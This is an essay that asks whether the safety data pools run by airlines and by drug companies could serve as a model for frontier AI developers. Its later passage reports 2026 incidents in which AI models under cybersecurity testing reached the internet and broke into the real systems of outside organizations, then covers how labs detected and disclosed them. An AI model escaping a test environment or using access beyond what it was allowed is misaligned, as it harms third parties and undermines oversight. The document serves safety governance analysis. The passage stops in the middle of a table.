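# Why safety data sharing in aviation and pharmaceuticals may not transfer to frontier AI developers

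## How do airlines and drug companies pool safety data, and who wants AI developers to copy them?

In a safety data pool, rival firms give safety records to a central body, whose analysts look for patterns and report their findings back to the firms. US airlines have run one since 2007, and drug companies have run a series of them since 2010 to share the results of toxicity tests on animals. Many people now want frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to do the same. Six of these developers already exchange some safety information.

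Whether this way of pooling safety data would work for AI developers depends on structural differences between the industries, meaning lasting differences in technology, market, law or politics rather than in habit or goodwill. For example, airlines fly much the same aircraft as their rivals, thousands of times a day, while a company that trains language models has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Not every structural difference makes pooling less effective, and identifying the ones that do requires some knowledge of how the existing pools work.

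### Airlines

Airlines collect safety data from their aircraft and their staff. Flight recorders log thousands of data points on every flight, and for decades they were used mainly to explain crashes. Airlines now also use software to analyze recordings of ordinary flights, a practice called flight-data monitoring (in the United States, Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA). In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins describes how analysts use it to spot landing approaches that are becoming riskier before an accident happens. Because the recorders run whether or not anything goes wrong, airlines also know their exposure, meaning the amount of activity, and can divide the number of events by it to get a rate.

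Recorders show what an aircraft did but often not why, so airlines depend on people to explain it. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and mechanics report safety problems, and a committee investigates each report and chooses a non-disciplinary remedy, according to Business Aviation Insider's *The Value of Data Sharing*. This is called non-punitive reporting because employees are promised, within limits, that nobody will use an honest report to punish them.

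Each airline deals with its own findings first. The Flight Safety Foundation says the carrier keeps "primary responsibility" for identifying and correcting threats. Airlines also pool data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program that the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched in October 2007.

The FAA sponsors ASIAS, but the airlines' data are held by the MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit research organization that is neither an airline nor a regulator. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes the arrangement. MITRE stores the records, checks their quality and, instead of the FAA, signs the memorandum that enrolls each member. FAA staff cannot see which operator a record came from, and because the agency does not possess the data, nobody can obtain them from it through a freedom-of-information request.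 The agreements allow members to use what they learn only for safety, and rule out commercial, competitive, punitive and litigation purposes.

In return, members get dashboards of de-identified data, from which MITRE has removed anything that shows the source, and benchmarks that let an operator compare itself with the whole industry. Harder questions are handled in directed studies, in which a working group gets closer to the raw records. According to the ASIAS members' portal, a board of government and industry representatives has to authorize these studies. MITRE's analysts also combine the airlines' data with radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* gives the example of cockpit warnings about high ground that pilots thought wrong or overcautious. A crew that hears enough false alarms may ignore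 a true one. The analysts used several sources to work out what was setting off the warnings when the aircraft was in no danger.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is responsible for acting on such findings. It is a safety consortium, a standing body of firms and regulators that agrees on fixes. It was formed in 1997, the year after the ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 crashes killed 340 people. Its fixes, called safety enhancements, are voluntary and range from new airspace procedures to redesigned avionics and extra crew training. The terrain-warning study led to three of them. The history in ASIAS's *About* credits CAST with an 83% cut in the fatal accident rate over its first decade, before ASIAS existed. CAST did not adopt its first enhancements based entirely on pooled data, with no accident or incident to prompt them, until 2014.

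ASIAS began with seven airlines by its own count, or four according to McCollum. In mid-2026 it listed 45 commercial air carriers, 161 general aviation and on-demand carriers, 17 helicopter operators and a few manufacturers, universities and flight schools. Around 2022, its 46 airlines accounted for over 99% of US airline operations. In 2015, the airlines' part of the database already held data from "many millions" of flights and hundreds of thousands of staff reports.

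ASIAS has produced less than those numbers might suggest. It reports well over 150 completed studies, 24 CAST safety enhancements and three FAA safety alerts (its timeline shows four). Most of the studies evidently led to no enhancement, especially since a single study can produce three. They did not necessarily fail, because a study can find that a suspected hazard is minor or that an earlier fix is working. Still, each agreed change takes a great deal of data and analysis.

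### One precursor, from cockpit to procedure

A precursor is an event or condition known to come before a kind of accident. The unstable approach is a standard example. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Unstabilised approaches* (2025) defines it as an approach that does not meet set criteria for a stable descent, such as speed, altitude, descent rate and alignment with the runway.

In a pool for business jets described by the Flight Safety Foundation, software detected events from flight recordings, so the crew didn't have to report them. It flagged an event whenever the aircraft was above or below the proper glide path, or out of line with the runway, by more than a set amount. It also flagged certain warnings from the ground-proximity system. Setting such criteria takes work. EASA, the European regulator, had its own data pool run a study to decide what detection logic to use,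 which part of the flight to examine and how to grade severity.

Once an operator has passed its flagged and de-identified flights to the pool, analysts can answer questions that no single operator could, such as whether unstable approaches are increasing at a particular airport. In the business-jet pool, for example, analysts found that unstable approaches were 20 times more likely in visual conditions than in instrument conditions. The pool and the Flight Safety Foundation wrote safe landing guidelines for the participants, then used the same flight data to check whether crews followed them. According to earlier figures from the Flight Safety Foundation, the pool's rate of unstable approaches fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. More operators joined during those years, so part of the fall may reflect the change in membership rather than a change in how crews flew.

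ASIAS studied the same precursor in general aviation in 2020, which led to a mild fix, a safety briefing that reminded crews to watch their aircraft's energy on approach. Denver's airport made a stronger change. Aircraft landing side by side on two parallel runways there kept setting off collision-avoidance alerts. ASIAS analysts supported a joint FAA and industry team, and in 2022 the airport adopted an approach path to one of the runways that was offset by three degrees. ASIAS describes this as the end of "a decade-long effort".

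### Drug companies

A company has to test a new drug on animals before testing it on people. The reports stay in company archives, where outsiders rarely see them. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) give two reasons in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*. Journals have little interest in publishing routine toxicology, and even after a compound fails, its owner may still be working on related ones and not want competitors to see the chemistry.

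The eTOX project, which ran from 2010 to 2017, set out to open those archives to the companies' own toxicologists. Thirteen drug companies took part, with European Union and industry funding. Most of the reports were on paper or in scanned files, so staff had to find them, get legal clearance and extract the results by hand. Companies also used different words for the same organ or lesion, and the words had changed over the years, so the project copied the original terms and had curators map them to a common list. By 2014 the curators had mapped 98% of the terms for organs but only 67% of the terms for what pathologists saw under the microscope.

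Lhasa Limited, a not-for-profit organization that eTOX called its honest broker, held the data at several levels of secrecy. All participants could see the non-confidential data. Only the owner and Lhasa could see the confidential data, unless the owner signed a secrecy agreement with someone who wanted to build a predictive model from them. Some data never left the company that owned them. When the project ended, eTOX held 8,196 studies on 1,947 compounds, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021).

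Its successor, eTRANSAFE (2017 to 2023), had less trouble with data formats, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then made a standard electronic format compulsory for new submissions. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE* that the project's thirteen companies contributed almost 10,000 studies, including data on individual animals. Secrecy remained the main difficulty. At the project's midpoint, Pognan and colleagues classed 91% of the donated data as impossible to share even inside the consortium, which meant that the broker held the data but the other companies could not see them.

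The project's answer was what it called partial sharing, in which a company would release everything measured in an animal study but withhold the chemical structure, the compound's name and code, its biological target, the disease it was meant to treat, the results of certain laboratory screens and the company's own name. Toxicologists can still use the remaining data to work out the normal range for untreated animals or compare how often a given kind of damage occurs in rats and dogs. Someone who finds a rare lesion can privately ask the data's owner for more information. Data also become less sensitive over time, so a company may be able to share in some years what it withholds today.

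Sanz and colleagues describe how toxicologists used the pool to study which test animal gives the best warning of skin damage from kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. The damage can be severe enough to limit the dose. The toxicologists searched the pooled animal studies for skin damage and found four of these drugs with data from more than one species. They then looked up the same four in clinical trial records and in the FDA's database of side effects. Three had caused severe skin reactions in patients. Two of those three had caused the same kind of severe damage in rats, while monkeys had proved less sensitive. Four drugs is a small sample, though an earlier analysis of a wider range of drugs had a similar result. This work produced a finding that each company can act on as it chooses, whereas the aviation cases led to a guideline or a flight path.

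eTRANSAFE announced that the software company Instem took over its search platform as a commercial product when the project closed. Data pooling continued in a narrower form. *Transitional initiatives for advancing the phasing out of the use of animals* (Sanz, Matyjasiak and colleagues, 2025) describes VICT3R, in which 20 pharmaceutical and crop science companies share records only of control animals, which received no test compound. The aim is to reuse those records so that future studies need fewer animals. A donor uploads the data to an honest broker, curators clean them, and the donor approves the cleaned version before it enters the database. As of December 2025, the database held data from 6,444 studies and 101,029 animals, according to *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data* (Dammann, Vaas and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, the companies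 still had to be identified by letter, from A to J.

Data on control animals are about as pre-competitive as data can get, meaning that firms can share them without giving away what they compete on. Sanz and colleagues think drug safety in general is somewhat pre-competitive too, since it is not the main thing companies compete on. The 91% figure suggests a qualification, because safety results that may be harmless in themselves are tied to specific compounds, which companies do compete on.

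### The six steps, and a test

Airlines and toxicologists pool quite different things, but the work breaks down into the same six steps.

1. Notice events. Without a recorder or a willing witness there is nothing to share.
2. Record them comparably. Two firms have to mean the same thing by the same entry, and need to know their exposure if they want to compare rates.
3. Hand them over safely, so that the records cannot help a competitor or a prosecutor.
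4. Gather enough to see a pattern. A business operator that makes 1,000 flights a year counts as busy, and can learn little from its own statistics.
5. Link the pattern to serious harm. An unstable approach is worth counting because such approaches are known to precede crashes.
6. Adopt the fix in time, while the hazard it addresses still exists.

A structural difference blocks transfer only if it breaks one of these steps and nothing can replace that step. Existing pools have found substitutes for steps they lost. CAST began by studying crashes, and as those became rare, its members turned to precursors in routine flight data. Drug companies could not share their compounds, so they arranged to share the rest. Anyone who calls a difference fatal therefore has to say which step it breaks and why no substitute would work. If someone considers the difference harmless, they have to describe the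 substitute, and one that firms already use counts for more than a proposed one. A step can also survive in a weakened form. At its midpoint, eTRANSAFE was a working pool, but a much poorer one than its total holdings implied.

### What AI developers already share

Frontier AI developers already share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has had a mandate to set up secure channels for this since its launch in July 2023. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The first members to do so were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

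The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three categories of information the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the information shared might include who is behind them or how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, a restriction much like the one ASIAS members accept.

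In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said it was unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The update clarified some of this, but it doesn't state how many items were shared or include a case in which an outsider could trace a report to a changed safeguard. ASIAS publishes both kinds of information, though it has had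 eighteen years to accumulate them.

Of the six steps, the Forum has done the most on the third. Its lawyers and engineers have built a channel through which competitors are willing to share sensitive material. According to the public description, the channel mainly carries news of attacks and dangerous abilities. This is closer to the threat intelligence that computer security teams trade than to airlines' records of every flight. The Forum may want to go further. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommended voluntary channels as the better place for near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and for precursors too minor for formal reporting.

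AI developers may also soon have a body to agree on fixes. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to launch their own safety standards body around the turn of the year. They intended it to operate without government oversight, whereas the FAA has been a member of CAST from the start.

### Who argues for copying aviation

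Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make the academic case in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which they think consortia have been key to improving safety. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use frontier AI firms' expertise and resources to address emerging risks without overburdening the firms. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was set up around the US government's AI safety institute. They also make two recommendations to national regulators.

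They claim only that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in governing AI, not that these are sufficient, and they qualify the lessons before applying them to AI. Because they studied two industries where consortia did well, their cases can show what success looked like but not how often consortia fail, or whether these two industries had advantages that AI developers lack.

Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, proposes a closer copy, an organization modeled on CAST that would bring together AI companies, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button for reporting unsafe or invented answers to both the company and the organization. The organization would also collect data directly from AI systems, as ASIAS does from aircraft. Higgins grants that this "may not be the ultimate solution". The button would produce many reports,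 but they would come from the general public rather than from trained crews who share a vocabulary, which makes the second step harder than it is for ASAP.

The companies make a version of the argument too. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum named aviation and nuclear energy as industries that had faced "analogous challenges" and from which AI could learn. It also warned that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge. The Forum has an interest in giving this warning, which is also an argument for legal protection, but the drug companies' locked data support the point about competition.

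Higgins likens today's AI industry to aviation in its early years, when flying was far more dangerous. The comparison gives limited reason for optimism, because aviation did not get the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) until 1997, ninety-four years after the first powered flight.

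## Did the older programs begin with the conditions that AI lacks?

When airlines began pooling safety data, only one of the three conditions that frontier AI largely lacks was clearly in place, which was aircraft that changed slowly. Most of the agreed measures of what counts as unsafe, and much of the trust between airlines, pilots and the regulator, developed after sharing had started. This weakens a common objection to copying aviation, which is that airlines could pool data only because all three conditions already existed. If all three had to come first, AI developers would have to wait a long time before sharing data.

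### The crash of TWA 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, while descending toward Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

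The idea of such a mechanism predated the crash. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a task force of senior pilots that recommended incident reporting in the early 1970s. The task force concluded that people who reported would need anonymity and possibly immunity. The FAA was in a poor position to offer either, because participants in its earlier, supposedly cooperative study of near midair collisions came to believe that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they gave it. When the FAA opened its own reporting program in the spring of 1975, most aviation organizations opposed it.

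The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. Eisenbraun calls NASA an "honest broker", the term the eTOX drug project later used for Lhasa. The aviation organizations agreed to recommend the new version after the FAA offered immunity and removed the names of airlines and aircraft models from the database. NASA dates the agreement between the two agencies to August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976.

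If a pilot reported a violation within five days, the FAA did not discipline the pilot or anyone else involved. This protection did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still act on reckless or willful conduct that it learned about independently. NASA's analysts phoned some of the people who filed reports for more detail, and aimed to remove everyone's identity from the reports within 72 hours. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the program received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards in its first quarter.

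The FAA still doubted the program. In 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency believed the immunity kept it from enforcing its rules properly. The aviation community protested at once, and Bond settled for a compromise. When evaluators asked that year whether the program had improved safety, the FAA's answers were largely negative, while pilots and industry groups named significant benefits. One of the program's alerts had led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain. The program later grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

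### Why airlines left their recorders alone

US airlines had flight recorders long before they used them to monitor ordinary flights. The government required the recorders from 1958, when they captured only six measurements. Airlines in Europe and Asia were the first to analyze data from routine flights. As late as December 1997, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted about 33 foreign airlines with programs for doing this and only four in the United States.

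Pilots and airline managers told GAO they were holding back because they feared that the FAA might use the data to punish them, journalists might obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and opponents might demand it in lawsuits. The fear of punishment had a basis in law. AVweb points out that the FAA was supposed to prosecute deviations that affected safety, so an airline that shared its recordings might have been giving the FAA evidence.

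Several measures reduced this resistance. In 1995 the FAA started a $5.5 million demonstration project and bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines. It required each participant to reach an agreement with its pilots' union. In October 1996 Congress passed a law that barred the FAA, in certain circumstances, from disclosing safety information submitted voluntarily. Airlines still faced the risk of lawsuits, which they had to fight case by case. The FAA chose not to require monitoring because its project manager thought a mandate would stifle innovation and produce minimal compliance.

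Airlines also had a financial reason to collect the data, whether or not they shared it. The FAA estimated that a program covering 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents.

Airlines still lacked common measures. Each airline's software checked flights for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as a steep descent, but it used thresholds the airline had set itself, so two airlines could disagree about whether the same landing deserved attention. Non-punitive monitoring became an international standard for operators of some large aircraft only in January 2005, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). ASIAS, which pools the airlines' recordings, began in 2007.

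### CAST wrote its method as it went

CAST, the consortium that agrees on fixes, also came out of a series of disasters. AeroSafety World (2007) counts 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997, with 841 deaths. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, writes in the article that agreeing to work together was the easy part, because nobody had yet worked out how to do it.

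CAST therefore told its first team to develop a procedure while applying it. The team took ten well-documented investigations of crashes in which crews had flown aircraft into the ground while still in control of them. It laid out the sequence of events in each crash, identified what had gone wrong, proposed 106 interventions, and scored each for how well it would probably work. A second team assessed whether each intervention was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable on schedule, free of lengthy rulemaking and acceptable to the public. Later teams refined the scoring and proposed 192 interventions for approach and landing accidents and 292 for loss of control.

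CAST began by assigning every accident to a single type. It later developed a classification with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that let analysts put one event in several categories. CAST also adopted a rule that members could not pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent, without waiting for general trust to develop. Higgins adds that the group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. That norm, which now looks like a natural feature of the industry, was partly the consortium's decision.

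### Drug companies started without a disaster

When the toxicology data pool eTOX started in 2010, companies already had archives full of broadly similar animal studies, so the activity was stable, as flying was. The other two conditions were not in place. eTOX's curators built a common vocabulary while the project was running, and companies were still hiding most of their data from one another halfway through its successor, eTRANSAFE.

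These pools mainly changed how companies plan and interpret animal tests. The skin-damage study, for example, gives a company a reason to look at rats as well as monkeys. This helps toxicologists, but it doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

### How much safer did pooling make flying?

The Flight Safety Foundation says fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, CAST's first decade. AeroSafety World put the reduction in risk at 73% by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year, slightly short of the goal.

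The 73% figure comes from a model. CAST's analysts scored each past accident for severity, then estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident. The total is in effect an average weighted by severity. It is the share of the old risk that the fixes should have removed if the analysts' judgments were right, but the analysts were judging their own organization's work.

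The 83% figure has a different weakness in that it does not isolate CAST's share. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Chance probably played a part too. CAST was a response to what AeroSafety World calls an "unusual series" of accidents, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even without intervention. The ten-year baseline reduces this problem, but it includes most of the bad run.

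Warning equipment is the most obvious rival explanation for the improvement. Large US airliners had to carry collision-avoidance systems by the end of 1993. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to install improved terrain-warning systems, which compare an aircraft's position with a stored map to warn the crew earlier. Flying into terrain was one of the three biggest causes of death on CAST's list, so this equipment could account for a good part of the improvement. But CAST included terrain warning in its own plan, so the equipment's effect is not fully separate from CAST's work. This case does show that a consortium can promote a powerful fix based on crash investigations, without a pool of routine data.

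Most of the decline came before ASIAS existed, which supports the same conclusion. Since then, there have been too few fatal crashes to measure the pool's effect by counting them. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

Worldwide figures help only a little. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) reports one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, so the accident rate fell by about 65%. Most of the world's airlines are outside ASIAS, which suggests that much of the progress did not depend on it. But many of those airlines monitor their own flights, and some have adopted CAST's fixes. China committed to 27 of them.

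The better evidence for pooling therefore comes from particular hazards that someone found and removed. GAO describes a US airport with an unusually high rate of steep descents at a single runway. An airline's recordings showed that air traffic control had set the approach too high, and the FAA changed it. Learning is patchy even for individual hazards. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots and found that opportunities to learn were missing especially when the cause was a pilot's poor decision.

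### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's recommended maximum altitude over the eastern shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airplane.

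The danger was on record before the crash. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes. The analysis compares several sets of records on encounters between aircraft near the airport. The sets cover different periods, but most of each period is before the crash.

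| Record | What it counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 18 a year |
| Ground receivers | Collision-avoidance commands to pilots within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 a month |
| FAA radar-based data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 a month |
| The same data | The same, within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
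| FAA risk-detection system | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

The numbers vary so much partly because, half a century after TWA 514, the FAA still had no standard definition of a close encounter, one of US aviation's oldest hazards. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that after the collision, ASIAS supplied early estimates that conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data.

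The records were also scattered among organizations that could not see each other's data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, but had no access to the two FAA systems that measured distances between aircraft. ASIAS could have used data from one of those systems and from the ground receivers, but did not actively monitor either. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Price reports that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. When a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment set off a warning in an airliner, the helicopter's pilots might never learn of it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as investigators told it about such events.

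The FAA had access to more safety data than anyone else. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its risk-detection system produced 874 reports of possible hazards around the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they focused on whether anyone had broken a rule.

Some of the airport's controllers recognized the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving or closing that part of the route. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts, but the agency refused, saying that "hotspots" was a term for hazards on the ground. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data and to act on recommendations.

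In the six-step process, people and machines noticed the encounters and collected plenty of data on them. The process failed at making the records comparable, judging that the encounters could lead to a crash, and adopting a fix. Trust had also weakened. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until after retiring. The FAA removed the section of the route from its charts in March 2025, about twelve years after the near collision that first led controllers to propose removing it.

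### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes were a different kind of failure, because the pool contained little relevant data. The aircraft entered service in May 2017 with a new automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died.

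Another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They regained control by switching off the electric motor that was moving the stabilizer on the tail, but their note to the mechanics didn't mention this. As with TWA 514, the next crew did not hear how an earlier crew had survived the problem.

ASIAS was poorly placed to help. The aircraft type had been flying for less than a year and a half, and neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines was a US carrier. Analysts also had no reason to search for a function that the manuals omitted. After the first crash the hazard was known, and Boeing and the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, but the software repair was not ready when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The history magazine Origins notes that critics call the FAA a "tombstone agency" because it tends to act only after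 people die.

The airspeed sensors on Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, failed in a way so rare that no single airline could have seen the pattern. When airlines compared their records after the crash, they found about a dozen similar cases, according to *Data Sharing* (Voss, 2012). An international pool might well have found those cases in time. With the MAX, by contrast, the people running such a pool would have needed to learn about a single flight, understand what had happened and warn other crews within a day.

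### What caused pooling, and what pooling produced

The older programs mostly developed agreed measures by pooling data. Airlines set their own thresholds before ASIAS, CAST improved its categories as it worked, and eTOX built its vocabulary from the companies' old reports. The lack of agreed measures caused problems, as the Washington example shows, but it did not stop any of the programs from starting.

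The FAA's 1975 program failed because people did not trust the agency, so the older programs evidently needed some trust to begin. But people had to trust only the organization that held their reports. ASRS succeeded with NASA in that role while pilots and the FAA were still fighting over immunity. Wider confidence grew as members saw how their data was handled. By 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, no member had left ASIAS over data misuse.

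Legal protection came earlier than either. Immunity was part of ASRS from the start, and the 1996 law on disclosure preceded ASIAS by eleven years. Voss argues that special legislation was essential to the American program, since regulators in many other countries must prosecute any violation they learn about. Legal protection looks like a real precondition for a large pool of company data.

Airlines also had several advantages that members of the data pools did not have to create. Their aircraft changed slowly and already carried recorders, and different airlines flew the same approaches and met the same hazards. Their disasters were public, and independent investigators explained them, which gave CAST its first material and politicians a reason to act. The drug companies shared data without relying on such disasters, but they had public funding and decades of similar studies.

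Airlines had neither agreed measures nor general trust in 1975, so the lack of both is a weak reason to think that AI developers cannot begin. A stronger objection is that AI developers may lack three things airlines already had: a stable activity to observe, failures that outsiders had investigated, and a regulator that could promise not to punish.

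## Does frontier AI lack routine events to report?

A common argument against copying aviation is that AI has no equivalent of airlines' recordings of every flight, only occasional failures that reach the news. If so, pooling safety data would fail at its first two steps, because developers would have few events to notice and no measure of total use from which to calculate event rates.

By late 2026 the argument was hard to sustain in that form. More than a billion people use AI services, which generate written records as they run. Developers also run huge numbers of tests on their models and keep transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning. Software can search all of these records. In the summer of 2026, a rival's bad news prompted Anthropic to search its test records, and it found serious events that nobody had noticed, one of them about seven months old.

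### Twenty days in July and August 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. It also said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

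On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the episode began around July 9, and OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its models were responsible.

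Anthropic started checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its tests of hacking ability the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the real systems of outside organizations. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and contacted the affected organizations. It published its findings on July 30 and encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

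After that, testers reported much of the news. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached an outside website during Irregular's tests, according to a second post by OpenAI (2026). On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had noticed unusual data transfers from one of its own exercises. It told OpenAI on August 3 that an OpenAI model was among those involved. On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The tester was again Irregular, according to sources in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

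In 2026, one company's disclosure led a direct competitor to find three hidden incidents within three days. That was fast by the standards of early aviation. Before TWA 514 crashed, six weeks had passed without news of United's near miss reaching TWA.

But the companies did this without a pool. In its July post, Anthropic gives OpenAI's public disclosure as the reason for the search and does not mention the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which both companies have signed. They may also have talked privately, but the publicly known events began when a victim noticed the intrusion and published what it knew. The incidents at Anthropic could not have come to light that way, because the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A pool is most useful for incidents like these, which are recorded but not reported by the victims.

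### One supplier to three rivals

All the cases Anthropic found, the one at Meta, and one of those at OpenAI came from Irregular's tests. Each company could see only its own transcripts. Pooling them would have made the common factor obvious, much as a cluster of steep descents was once traced to a single runway using airline recordings.

The companies attribute these cases to a configuration error that left internet access open when the models had been told there was none. Irregular, the supplier, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures all refer to one underlying issue from a single test scenario and "are not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's post fits this account poorly, since each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’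 in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident. Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been in total.

The problem was simple to fix once people knew about it. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The earliest known case dates from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If someone had found it in January and told Irregular, the later cases might not have happened. This is about the best argument for routine sharing from the summer, although it assumes that Irregular would have checked its other tests.

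### Four incidents out of how many?

Anthropic found the January case by accident while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and published the results. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) gives the publication date as September 9.

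According to Anthropic, the wider search had two stages. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but this rate is a poor measure of the hazard because most of the transcripts came from activities in which it could hardly have arisen. The search included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from training. An airline would get a similarly low rate if it divided its unstable approaches by every minute of recorder data, including the time its aircraft spent parked at the gate.

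The right divisor is the number of comparable test runs. As of July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The three incidents known at that point involved six runs, because four runs had attacked the same company in one incident. Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, a rate thousands of times higher.

| Events counted | Divided by | Rate |
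|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | All 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |
| The seven runs that make up those incidents | The same | 1 in 69 million |
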